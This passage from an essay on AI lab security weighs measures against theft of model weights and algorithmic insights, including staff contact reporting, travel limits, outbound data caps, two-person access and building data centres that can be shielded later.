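Reporting rules can apply to everyone with the same level of access. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, staff would report foreign contacts from the third level up and give notice of travel from the fourth. A rule about paid talks might have given GE a chance to warn Zheng before he went to Nanjing. But even a neutral rule burdens people unequally, because someone whose parents live abroad has far more to report. A company can reduce this burden by asking about offers of money, unusual requests and strangers who ask about work, and not about ordinary family contact.

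The stronger versions intrude much further into private life. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list strict policies on international travel, reports on relationships, searches of people leaving secure workspaces, and compulsory holidays during which irregularities may surface. Level 5 adds travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. These benchmarks are meant to protect algorithmic insights, which a researcher can carry abroad in their head. A travel ban is harder to justify for weights, since nobody can memorise them. A clean laptop with no useful logins would remove much of the risk from hotel Wi-Fi.

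### What to buy now and what can wait

Some of these measures make sense whether a developer follows the incident record or plans from what states can do, because they hinder criminals or careless insiders as well as spies. They include moderate limits on outbound data, two-person access to the weights, identity checks on new staff, clean laptops for travel and a safe way to report suspicious approaches. They also include requiring a second proof of identity on every network, including Wi-Fi, and deleting forgotten copies of the weights. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that existing standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints, the copies saved during training. Confidential computing also makes sense if the company's hardware already supports it and the slowdown is tolerable.

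The case for very tight outbound caps, X-rays of new servers, shielding, intensive staff monitoring and travel restrictions depends on the developer's estimates of p and L. A company whose model is little better than the open ones could reasonably decline all of them, but that choice would be much harder to justify for a company about to automate AI research with a model nobody else has.

Some measures take so long to prepare that waiting for better evidence would amount to deciding against them. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to do so. Developers would need secure buildings, staff vetting, supply chain checks and security features in AI chips. Customers have to ask for those features before the manufacturer finishes the chip's design. The draft's contributors include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy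 security chief of Anthropic and Rob Joyce, whose 2016 talk stressed basic upkeep. They do not necessarily endorse all of it, but it is consistent to think that most intrusions exploit basic mistakes and that a few companies should prepare for much more.

Preparing to add defences later is cheaper than building them all now. Suppose designing a new data centre so that it can take shielding later adds $10 million, and refitting an ordinary one would cost $100 million more than shielding a prepared one. The $10 million is worth spending if the chance of needing the shielding is above 10%, even without counting the years a refit would take.

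Rules about staff behaviour can mostly wait, since a company can ban phones or restrict travel within weeks. They also burden employees the most of any measure. A developer could decide in advance what would lead it to introduce them, such as a confirmed implant in an AI server, a credible warning from an intelligence agency, or a new model that it considers too dangerous to sell.
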